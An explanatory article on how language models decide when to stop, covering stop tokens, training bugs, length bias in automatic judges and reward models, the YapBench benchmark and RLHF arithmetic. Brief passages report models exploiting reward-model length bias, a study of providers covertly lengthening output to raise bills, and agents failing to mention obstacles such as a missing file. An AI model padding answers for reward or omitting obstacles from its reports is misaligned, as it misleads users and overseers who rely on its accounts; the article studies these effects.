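# Training language models to be brief, end conversations and avoid needless prolongation

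## How a language model stops, and what stopping well means

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time. A token can be a short word, a fragment of a longer word or a punctuation mark. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that its developers have trained further to answer messages. The process that produces an answer's words also determines its length, and it can run too long in three ways. An answer can continue after the person has what they need. A complete answer can end with a question or an offer that invites another message. A conversation can continue when it should finish. Each of these has an opposite, in which the model stops too soon.

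### The stop token

At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. One token, the stop token, represents no text. Engineers usually call it the end-of-sequence or EOS token, and generation stops when the software picks it. *Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes this by giving a blank filler, the padding token, probability one at every position after the stop token.

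As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, a chat also reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, with special markers to show where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. In the layout that PyTorch's *ChatMLTemplate* attributes to OpenAI, each message consists of an opening marker, the word "system", "user" or "assistant", the text, and a closing marker. Before each reply, the software adds the marker that opens an assistant message, because without it the model may continue the user's message. When the model produces the closing marker, the software treats it as a stop token and returns the turn to the user.

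End-of-reply markers differ between models, even between two that started from the same base, so the software needs to know which token to watch for. Forgather's *eos and generate stopping* warns that if a model's settings list no such token, only the cap on length will end the reply.

### How a small probability sets the length

Write $h_t$ for the chance that the model stops at position $t$, given that it has not stopped before. A reply has length $T$, counting the stop token, if the model passes up every earlier chance to stop and takes the one at $T$:

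$$P(T) = h_T \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} (1-h_t)$$

The product is the chance that the reply is still running at position $T$. *Symbolic Autoencoding for Self-Supervised Sequence Learning* (2024) uses the same product to pass a training signal back to the stop token.

Suppose $h$ is the same at every position. The mean length is the sum, over all positions, of the chance that the reply gets that far, which is $1 + (1-h) + (1-h)^2 + \dots = 1/h$. Lowering $h$ from 1% to 0.5% therefore doubles the mean length from 100 tokens to 200. It also more than quadruples the share of replies that run past 300 tokens, from about 5% to about 22%.

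No real model has a constant $h$. The chance of stopping is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and jumps where the text could reasonably end. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) measured something similar in reasoning models, which write out their working before the answer and close it with a special marker. More than 50 tokens before the point where the model closed its working, the typical probability of that marker was below one in ten billion. A more realistic toy model can therefore stop only at the end of a paragraph. If it stops at each paragraph's end with probability one half, replies average two paragraphs, and if the probability is one quarter, they average four. Halving the chance of stopping still doubles the average length, but the extra text now comes in whole paragraphs.

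### How training teaches a model to stop

Developers first pretrain a model by teaching it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, in which a stop token separates one document from the next. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes training text in which the stop token makes up 0.1% of all tokens. A model at this stage learns where articles and web pages end, but it has had little practice at ending answers.

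Fine-tuning on example dialogues teaches a language model when to stop. Training lowers the loss, which Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* defines as the sum of the negative log probabilities that the model gave to each token in the example. Developers can restrict the sum to the assistant's replies. The sum includes the stop token at the end of a reply, so training raises the probability of stopping after text that looks like a finished reply. The model learns what a finished reply looks like from the examples. If their writers explained at length, or closed every answer with an offer of more help, the model learns to do the same before stopping.

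The next stage is often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes its steps in an open reproduction of OpenAI's early work on summaries. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developers use this preference data to train a second model, the reward model, to give preferred answers higher scores. Then the language model, called the policy in this setting, writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely while keeping the policy near its fine-tuned starting point.

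In this last step, the reward model scores the answer as a whole, and nobody marks where it should have ended. Huang and colleagues take the score at the stop token. In one short summary they print, the reward model's output is −1.83 two tokens before the end, 0.24 at the final question mark and 0.65 at the stop token, so the summary's score is 0.65. An answer that hits the length cap has no stop token to score, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, recommends penalising it. RLHF set up this way discourages answers that never end and favours ending an answer wherever the reward model scores it highest.

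Preference training can also make a model less likely to stop when its reply is complete. *TD-DPO* (2026) tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference data without a separate reward model, on dialogues about autism therapy. It gave each model a complete reference reply and measured the probability of the stop token at the end of that reply and over the next 16 tokens. This probability was consistently lower after DPO than after fine-tuning alone. The study covers one narrow kind of dialogue, but it measures $h$ directly, while most work on length only counts words.

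### When the stop token drops out of the loss

Training examples differ in length, so the software fills out the short ones with padding tokens and excludes those tokens from the loss. Some models come without a padding token, and a common shortcut is to use the stop token for padding too. The real stop token is then also excluded from the loss, so the model is trained on every word of the reply but not on ending it. Huang and colleagues warn that the resulting model often keeps generating summary text without end. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* both recommend using separate tokens for padding and stopping.

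Li, Yuan and Xu at Baidu measured the damage from a bug of this kind in a later round of pretraining. After a further 200 billion tokens, their model had improved on nearly every test. But its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 47.27 to 25.14, which made the model look worse at reasoning.

Li and colleagues then read the outputs on 5,545 questions that had short, fixed answers. The extracted response began with the correct answer 69% of the time, up from 50% before the extra training. But the scoring software accepted only 37% of those correct beginnings, because in the rest the model had kept writing. About 60% of the surplus passages opened with the marker for the start of a new web page. The training data had stop tokens in the right places, but the training code left them out of the loss. The team included them in the loss, changed nothing else and trained again. Correct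 beginnings stayed at 69%, the scorer accepted 99.7% of them, and BBH rose to 66.44. The model's ability to answer correctly was therefore separate from its ability to stop after the answer, which depended on including the stop token in the loss.

Padding can also make a model stop too early. Diffusion language models fill in many positions of a text at once instead of working from left to right, and developers commonly pad their training examples with stop tokens that count towards the loss. *BackPlay* (2026) reports that when most examples are short, the large number of stop tokens teaches such a model to end far too early, and that counting only the first 16 stop tokens after each reply in the loss fixed the problem. Left-to-right models don't have this problem, according to *VoidPadding* (2026), because no position in them can see the padding that comes after it.

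### Two papers from 2020

Before chatbots were in wide use, researchers worried about text that never ended at all. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, traced the trouble to the software that picks the tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. Top-k sampling draws from the $k$ likeliest, and nucleus sampling from the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities together pass a threshold. All of them discard the remainder of the vocabulary. If the stop token sits just outside the chosen group at every step, the text runs forever, even though the model gives stopping a positive probability throughout and would certainly stop under a draw from the full vocabulary. (The $h_t$ in the formula above has to be the chance after this selection. Under greedy decoding a 30% chance of stopping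 counts as zero if some other token has 31%.)

Welleck and colleagues proved that such cases exist and then looked for them in practice. They fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by greedy decoding. In 37.91% of cases it had not stopped within 500 tokens. One remedy was to keep the stop token among the tokens the model could choose from at every step. Another was to rebuild the model so that its probability of stopping could only rise as the text went on. The rebuilt GPT-2 always stopped, but it predicted real text less well, and its perplexity (lower is better) rose from 20.92 to 27.25. To stop in the right place, a model also needs its probability of stopping to fall when the text passes a possible ending and starts a new sentence, which this design prevents.

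Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, tested how learning to stop affects the rest of a model. They trained pairs of small networks, one with stop tokens in its data and one without, and tested both on sequences longer than any in training, with the researchers supplying the correct length. On closing brackets in sequences ten times longer than those in training, the networks trained without stop tokens scored between 0.86 and 0.98, and those trained with them scored between 0.60 and 0.68. On the standard split of SCAN, where a network turns commands such as "walk left twice" into lists of actions, the network trained without stop tokens scored 61% and the other scored 18%. The networks showed no consistent difference in translation from German.

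The internal states suggested a reason. Networks that had to predict the ending tracked their position in the sequence, roughly as a counter would, and failed on sequences longer than those they were trained on. In the bracket task, a simple classifier could still tell from those states whether the sequence was complete. Newman and colleagues accepted that a model without a stop token is not usable by itself and speculated that a better design might track which parts of the input the output had covered.

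The GPT-2 model in these experiments had never seen a reply with an end-of-turn marker. Chat models now train on dialogues full of them, and the summarisers that Huang and colleagues trained with a distinct stop token always learned to stop. Runaway text still occurs in unusual cases. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model from NVIDIA that received a garbled string, wrote that it should ask for clarification, and then produced 19,498 more tokens of analysis until it reached the cap. A Qwen3.5 model settled on a short request for clarification, labelled it final, and then kept repeating the same ending. A larger token budget seldom helps in such cases. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, a larger budget allowed two ordinary reasoning models to finish 35 of 39 unfinished runs, but only two more answers were correct.

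For everyday requests, then, the open question is more where a reply ends than whether it does, and a model can stop too early or too late. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) describes translation systems that stopped too early because they gave short outputs too much probability, and image-captioning models, trained on long captions, that kept writing after they had covered everything in the picture.

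### Three decisions about stopping

A chatbot's stopping point involves three decisions, and a model can get one right and another wrong.

Ending the answer means producing the stop token once the text is a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest one that is correct, clear and enough for the person who asked. When the answer is complete, the model either ends its turn with the stop token or begins a closing offer, such as a proposal to turn the answer into a table. The stop token can't end the conversation, because it only passes the turn to the user. To end the conversation, the model can say goodbye and add nothing more, or close the chat if developers have supplied an end-conversation tool.

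| Decision | Too late | Too early |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the answer | Asked what year a bridge opened, the model gives the year and four paragraphs on its construction. | Asked how to mend a puncture, the model stops before the step of finding the glass in the tyre. |
| Ending the turn | After translating one sentence as asked, the model proposes a formal version, a casual version and a grammar lesson. | Asked for a child's dose of a medicine, the model gives a general figure and does not ask the child's weight. |
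| Ending the conversation | The user says it is time for bed, and the model replies with a new question. | The user swears about a failed repair but still needs help, and the model closes the chat. |

A crude fix for the problems in the middle column causes the problems in the right-hand column. Raising the probability of the stop token everywhere would trim the history of the bridge, but it would also cut off the puncture repair. Banning questions at the end of a reply would remove the question about the child's weight. Both changes would count as improvements on a test that rewards only brevity.

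### Whose interest the ending serves

Alignment research aims for AI systems that pursue what people want from them, not a proxy for it. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually wants to get the answer and return to what they were doing. Training instead relies on the judgments of raters who don't need either of the answers they compare, so an extra paragraph takes them little effort to read and may look thorough. If raters or reward models favour length even slightly, RLHF lowers the chance of stopping at each natural ending, which, by the arithmetic above, makes replies much longer.

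Pricing can also encourage longer output. Many companies sell access to models by the token, and *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) examines how a provider could covertly lengthen its output to raise the bill. The manipulations it tests sharply reduce the average probability of the stop token. Stronger or combined versions reduce it little further, because the probability is already so low. The paper gives no evidence that any company does this. Under a flat subscription, a company has an incentive to keep each answer short, because it pays for every extra token. But it may still profit from customers who return often and stay long, so its interests are more likely to conflict with theirs over closing offers and drawn-out goodbyes than over long answers.

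Users don't always want a conversation to end. Some people come to a chatbot to think aloud or for company, and an abrupt ending would fail them. Others keep replying late at night and regret it in the morning. Counting messages isn't enough to tell these two groups apart.

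## Measuring excess length

A word count can't show whether a model stopped in the right place, because 300 words may be too many for one question and too few for another. Researchers need a reference for comparison, and most have used a second answer to the same prompt and tried to separate the effects of length and quality. A newer approach is to write the shortest sufficient answer in advance and measure how much longer the model's answer is.

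### Do automatic judges prefer longer answers?

Developers often use one language model to judge others. The judge reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. A chatbot's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. A judge with a length bias favours the longer of two equally good answers.

AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this kind, has 805 instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo judges each chatbot's answers against a baseline set that it also wrote. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed only the requested length. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. Telling it to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information lowered the rate to 22.9%.

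Asking for detail may improve an answer as well as lengthen it, so a cleaner test of length bias holds the content fixed. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so a fair judge should have called a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter one. Three of the five judges clearly favoured the longer answers.

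Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, some of them released in 2026, and found almost no bias. They used MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers, and correlated the difference in length with the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge. All five of Soumik's judges were among the 21:

| Judge | Preference for the expanded answer (−1 to +1) | Correlation of length with verdict on MT-Bench |
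|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The MT-Bench answers differ in quality as well as length, so a judge's preference for length might not show up in the correlation if the longer answer was often worse. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising because they used only one set of judging instructions. Soumik's pairs isolate length better, but there are only 50 of them. Llama picked the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one, which is hard to attribute to chance. Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers is based on a margin of only six pairs. Length bias therefore seems to vary between judges, and a low correlation on ordinary answers doesn't rule it out.

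Four of Soumik's five judges also strongly preferred formatted text. Given the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold type and lists, they chose Markdown with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. Long chatbot answers tend to be heavily formatted, so formatting may partly explain judges' apparent preference for length.

### The length-controlled win rate

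Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval with a regression, a formula that they fitted to the judge's past verdicts. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, it adds up three terms and turns the sum into the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \text{logistic}(\text{model} + \text{length} + \text{instruction})$$

$$\text{model} = \theta_m - \theta_b, \qquad \text{length} = \phi_{m,b}\tanh(d/s), \qquad \text{instruction} = \gamma_x(\psi_m - \psi_b)$$

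The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The model term measures how much better one model is than the other overall. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The length term takes the difference between the lengths of the two answers, $d$, and divides it by the usual spread of such differences, $s$. The tanh function then flattens the result, so that a very large gap counts for little more than a large one. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model vary with length.

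After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all 805 instructions. The average estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose that for one instruction the model and instruction terms add up to zero and the length term is 0.6. The formula then gives a 65% chance of winning with the length term and 50% without it, so the whole advantage came from length.

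The correction reduced the effect of asking for detail. GPT-4 Turbo's score now ranged from 41.9% for concise answers to 51.6% for detailed ones. Older proprietary models with short answers moved up the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. The largest falls were among open-source models trained with RLHF. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous chatbots, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the gain could still be due to chance (p = 0.07).

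The correction can also reward answers that stop far too early. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers and cut most of them to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The judge's raw win rate for the resulting set was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%, because the bad answers were also the short ones and the regression attributed their losses to length. The team then added a penalty on large values of $\phi$, which lowered the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. A rival method, which averages the win rate separately over cases where the model's answer is longer and cases where it is shorter, did worse, with the same truncation raising its score by 40.8 points.

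Setting the length term to zero also treats every model's answers as if they were the baseline's length, which may not be the right length. GPT-4 Turbo's baseline answers average 363 words. A chatbot that writes 200 words more than people need neither gains nor loses from the extra words under this measure.

### Style control on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, makes a similar adjustment to human votes. Its ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression that gives each chatbot a strength and predicts the winner from the difference between two strengths. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, added four style features to the regression: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. The length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A gap of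 20 tokens therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

Length had by far the largest effect of the four. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the day, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

The adjustment has since become standard for text. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the scores, lists the style-controlled ranking as the default view of Arena's text leaderboard on 28 October 2026. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard went back to the plain regression in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently and the team wanted to study how. In May 2026 Arena added two more corrections for votes that it collects in the middle of ordinary chats. One removes an advantage for the model on the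 left of the screen, and the other an advantage for models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing leaderboard that controls for length, Markdown and the time an answer takes to load.

AlpacaEval's length correction removes an automated judge's preference for longer answers, while Arena's removes a preference that users expressed in their votes. Arena's correction is harder to justify if those users had good reason to want the longer answer.

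### When the extra length is information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that longer answers are preferred mostly because they contain more information. They divide quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability includes correctness, consistency and tone, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They estimate it by the answer's conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the answer adds beyond what the prompt already determines.

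To separate the two, they pasted each GPT-4 answer three times in a row. This tripled the length without adding information, and the judge, again GPT-4 Turbo, preferred the original more often than not. They also had GPT-4 fill answers with broad, unrelated details, and these lost heavily. Length alone evidently did not determine the judge's choices. But when they asked only for more or less detail, detailed answers beat ordinary ones and ordinary ones beat concise ones.

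People also disagreed with the length-controlled score. Human raters preferred GPT-4's concise answers to its ordinary ones only 10.81% of the time. The raw AlpacaEval win rate was 15.96%, and the length-controlled rate was 35.16%. When the prompt asked for relevance, logic and detail, people preferred the new answers 66.70% of the time, while the raw rate was 70.16% and the length-controlled rate was 49.37%. In both cases the correction moved the score further from the human preference rate. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in Arena's method. A worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and a regression on past votes can't show which of these led people to vote for it. They proposed randomised trials to find out.

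The first of two replies is that the length-controlled rate is meant to stop developers from climbing a leaderboard by padding, not to predict how people would vote between a long answer and a short one. AlpacaEval's designers originally left length alone because people in their data showed a similar bias toward long answers. But according to Dubois and colleagues, once the test became a public leaderboard, AI systems could exploit that bias much further than they could with human readers.

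The second reply, from Hu and colleagues themselves, is to match lengths before comparing answers. They had GPT-4 write five reference answers to each instruction, one for each 200-word band up to 1,000 words, and compared every test answer with the reference in its own band. The concise answers then had a win rate of 28.44% with the judge and 29.56% with people. This method avoids guessing at the effect of length, but it also hides excess, because a 600-word answer to a one-line question is now compared with another of about the same length. In one of their examples, which asks whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer of nearly 600 words to a short one that people preferred. Using a reference of similar length removed the disagreement, but it also removed the short answer from the comparison.

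People generally like detail but reject it when the question is simple. To measure how much of an answer is excess, someone has to decide what it needed to include.

### YapBench and the minimal sufficient answer

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, did this for 304 English prompts. Their benchmark, YapBench, came out in January 2026. It contains only prompts for which a short answer is plainly best, in three categories:

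- Category A has 60 prompts with little or no meaning, such as a row of dots, "42", "help" or "thanks". The right reply is a brief request for clarification or an acknowledgement.
- Category B has 126 factual questions with one stable answer, such as the capital of Australia.
- Category C has 118 requests for a single line of code or a single command, such as one that counts the lines in a file.

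Each prompt has a baseline, the team's minimal sufficient answer. The baseline had to make sense by itself, and removing any token should make it wrong or unclear. Where several short answers were possible, it had to follow common practice. The team cut each baseline down in internal review, and rewrote or dropped prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimum.

YapScore is the number of characters by which an answer exceeds its baseline. If $B_i$ is the length of the baseline for prompt $i$ and $L_i(M)$ the length of model $M$'s answer, then

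$$\text{YapScore}_i(M) = \max\{0,\; L_i(M) - B_i\}$$

The team counts characters because models divide text into tokens differently. The count leaves out Markdown symbols and any separate reasoning. For "Who wrote 1984?" the baseline is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. A model that answers "George Orwell wrote 1984." uses 25 characters and scores 12, the number of characters above the baseline. If it adds "It was published in 1949.", the score rises to 38.

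YapIndex combines these scores. The team takes the median score in each category, so that a few enormous answers don't dominate, and then averages the three medians with equal weight:

$$\text{YapIndex}(M) = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(Y_A + Y_B + Y_C)$$

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo has medians of 18, 36 and 14, which add up to 68 and average 22.7.

YapTax converts the excess into money. It counts the tokens beyond the baseline, $T_i(M) - T_i(b)$, and multiplies them by the model's price per output token, $p_M$. The result is the average extra cost of 1,000 prompts:

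$$\text{YapTax}_{\$1000}(M) = 1000 \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\{0,\; T_i(M)-T_i(b)\}\cdot p_M$$

At $10 per million tokens, an average excess of 100 tokens costs $1 per 1,000 prompts. An occasional very long answer raises YapTax, which uses a mean, but has little effect on the medians in YapIndex.

### Results for 76 models

The published leaderboard has 76 entries, some of which are the same model with reasoning switched on and off. GPT-3.5-turbo, the successor to the original ChatGPT model, came first with 22.7. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.AI, came last with 1,427, about 63 times as much. A selection of median excess characters shows how differently models reach similar totals:

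| Model | A: unclear input | B: short fact | C: one line of code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

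GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 Fast have nearly the same index but are wordy on different kinds of input. GPT-5 answered factual questions almost as briefly as the baselines but wrote at length in response to meaningless input. Grok handled meaningless input briefly but added a list of facts to its answers to simple questions. Given only "42", Google's Gemini 3 Flash also wrote at length, covering the novelist Douglas Adams, the metal molybdenum, the angle of rainbows, the baseball player Jackie Robinson and the code for the asterisk, and then asked whether the user was testing it.

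Turning on a model's reasoning mode had no consistent effect on the excess length of its visible answer. The index barely changed for Claude Opus 4.5 (97 without reasoning, 99.2 with it), fell by about half for DeepSeek V3.2 (from 426.2 to 215) and roughly tripled for Qwen-Plus (from 267.3 to 800.3).

Wordiness also shows little trend over time. Among 57 models with known release dates, newer ones were slightly wordier, with a correlation of 0.21. Release date therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation between models, and in a sample this small an equally strong correlation would turn up by chance more than one time in ten. The results show that capable models needn't be wordy, and Borisov and colleagues reasonably suspect that the difference comes from training after pretraining.

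The team also keeps a live leaderboard for new releases. The published figures stop at the end of 2025, so they exclude Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which joined Arena's text leaderboard in June and September 2026. The figures come from models run without a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, so the same models may be briefer or wordier in a consumer app.

### Answers that stop too soon

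A model that answers "Aldous Huxley" to the question about *1984* gets a perfect YapScore, because the wrong name also has 13 characters. A model that stops after "George" also gets a perfect score, because the formula turns negative scores into zero. A program that replied "OK" to every prompt would have a median excess of zero in all three categories and beat all 76 entries.

Borisov and colleagues left out a correctness check because they wanted to measure length separately from ability, and they chose questions easy enough for practically any modern chatbot. That is reasonable for the January ranking, since commercial models can correctly name the author of *1984*. But a correctness check is needed once a developer trains a model to lower its YapIndex, because the easiest way to do so may be to drop words that matter.

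The baselines are also less exact than their character counts make them seem. For the freezing point of water in Celsius, one of the paper's tables gives the baseline as "0°C" (three characters), while a worked example gives it as "0" (one character). Such differences hardly matter when a model runs 300 characters over, but they do near the top of the table. In category A, the shortest reply may not be the best one. "Please rephrase" is shorter than a friendly question about what the user is trying to do, but less useful to someone who has typed "help".

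A simple fix would be to report both the share of answers that are correct and sufficient and the median excess length among those answers. The program that always replied "OK" would then score badly on the first measure. A fair comparison of two models should calculate the median only over prompts that both answered adequately. Otherwise, a model could improve its median by failing the questions that need longer answers.

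Longer tasks need a list of what the answer must include. For the punctured tyre in the earlier example, the list would include finding the glass, and an answer without that step would lose marks however neat it was. YapBench has no such tasks yet. The team plans to add prompts that need a long answer, to guard against rewarding brevity for its own sake.

Automatic judges can recognise crude omissions. Soumik also gave the five judges 25 pairs in which one answer was a cut-off copy of the other, and they chose the complete one between 88% and 100% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did so without favouring the expanded answers in the other test, so a judge can detect missing content without favouring padded answers. However, a cut-off answer is easier to spot than one that reads smoothly but leaves out an important warning.

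Another measure, ConCISE, which Borisov and colleagues described in 2025, needs no baseline. A language model writes compressed versions of an answer, and a judge checks that they keep its meaning and the names in it. If much of the text can be removed without losing either, the answer was redundant. This check can't show whether the original answer left out something it should have included.

Such omissions matter most when the user hasn't watched the model work. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A score that counts only excess would reward a model for not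 mentioning the missing file.

### Extra words as a sign of uncertainty

A model's surplus text sometimes shows that it doesn't know the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2025) studied verbosity compensation, their term for a model using more words than it needs when told to be concise. According to Borisov and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found it across many models and datasets, and in about half of GPT-4's answers on some tasks. The wordy answers were often much less accurate than the concise ones. They were also associated with higher perplexity, meaning the model gave lower probabilities to the words it produced, and with other signs of uncertainty.

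The correlation doesn't show that the extra words caused the errors. A hard question could produce both, as when a student who has forgotten a date writes a paragraph about the period. In that case, training the model to be brief would leave it just as likely to be wrong and would remove a clue that the answer might be wrong. A better short answer would state the doubt. "Probably 1949, but I'm not certain" is longer than "1949", however, and the extra words would count as excess if the baseline assumed the answer was known.

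## Why reward models favour longer answers

A reward model that overrates long answers makes a chatbot write longer ones, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly. The fault usually starts small, with people choosing the longer of two answers somewhat more often. The reward model learns to use length as a shortcut for predicting their choices, and the policy learns to score higher by writing more.

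### From choices to scores

Standard RLHF trains the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which Arena also uses to rank chatbots. If the reward model gives two answers to the same prompt the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the chance that a rater prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters choose one answer with probability $p$, the gap that fits their choices is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If they choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the longer one therefore scores $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, higher. The formula does not depend on why a rater chose an answer. One rater may choose the longer answer because it covers an extra case and another because it looks thorough,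 and both choices raise its score.

Real preference data also favours longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the longer answer won 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time in three public datasets. The paper also tracked how confidently a reward model separated the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. On most pairs the model barely distinguished them. Where it was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, including in the overwhelming majority of pairs where it was confident but wrong. A few easy pairs in which the longer answer was the preferred one may therefore have strongly influenced what the model learned.

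The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests that reward models favour longer answers because they have to compress everything that makes an answer good into one number. Length is easier to represent in that number than conciseness, which depends on what the question needed.

### How a small preference becomes a large one

In the last stage of RLHF, the policy $\pi$ learns to earn a high reward without moving too far from the fine-tuned model it started as, the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far its probabilities have moved, and a coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving:

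$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The best possible policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

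Dividing the probabilities of two answers removes $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses this ratio to trace how any systematic bias in raters' choices carries over to the trained model. For the two equally good answers above, the gap is 0.405. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal starting probabilities, the ratio is $e^{4.05}$, so the trained policy is about 58 times as likely to write the longer answer. Dividing the gap by 0.1 raises the raters' odds of 1.5 to the tenth power. The table shows how often the optimal policy would write the longer answer.

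| $\beta$ | Raters choose the longer answer 51% of the time | Raters choose it 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98.3% |
| 0.04 | 73% | 99.996% |

The reward model's scores in this example reproduce the raters' choices exactly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about human preferences in general. If 51% of people prefer one answer and training maximises reward with no KL penalty, the policy always gives that answer. The penalty makes the result less extreme, but the policy then also picks up the reference model's tendencies. If the reference model wrote the short answer ten times as often as the long one, the policy's 58 to 1 ratio of long to short answers would fall to about 6 to 1.

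The effect is larger when an answer can keep growing. The earlier toy model can stop only at the end of a paragraph and does so half the time, so its answers average two paragraphs. If raters favour an answer with one more paragraph just 51% of the time, each paragraph adds 0.04 to the reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, each extra paragraph multiplies an answer's probability relative to the reference by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5. The chance of continuing at each break rises from 50% to about 75%, and the average answer doubles to about four paragraphs. At 52%, an answer's probability no longer falls as it gets longer, and only the cap on length would end the reply. Actual rewards level off eventually, but the example shows that a small bias among raters can make answers much longer.

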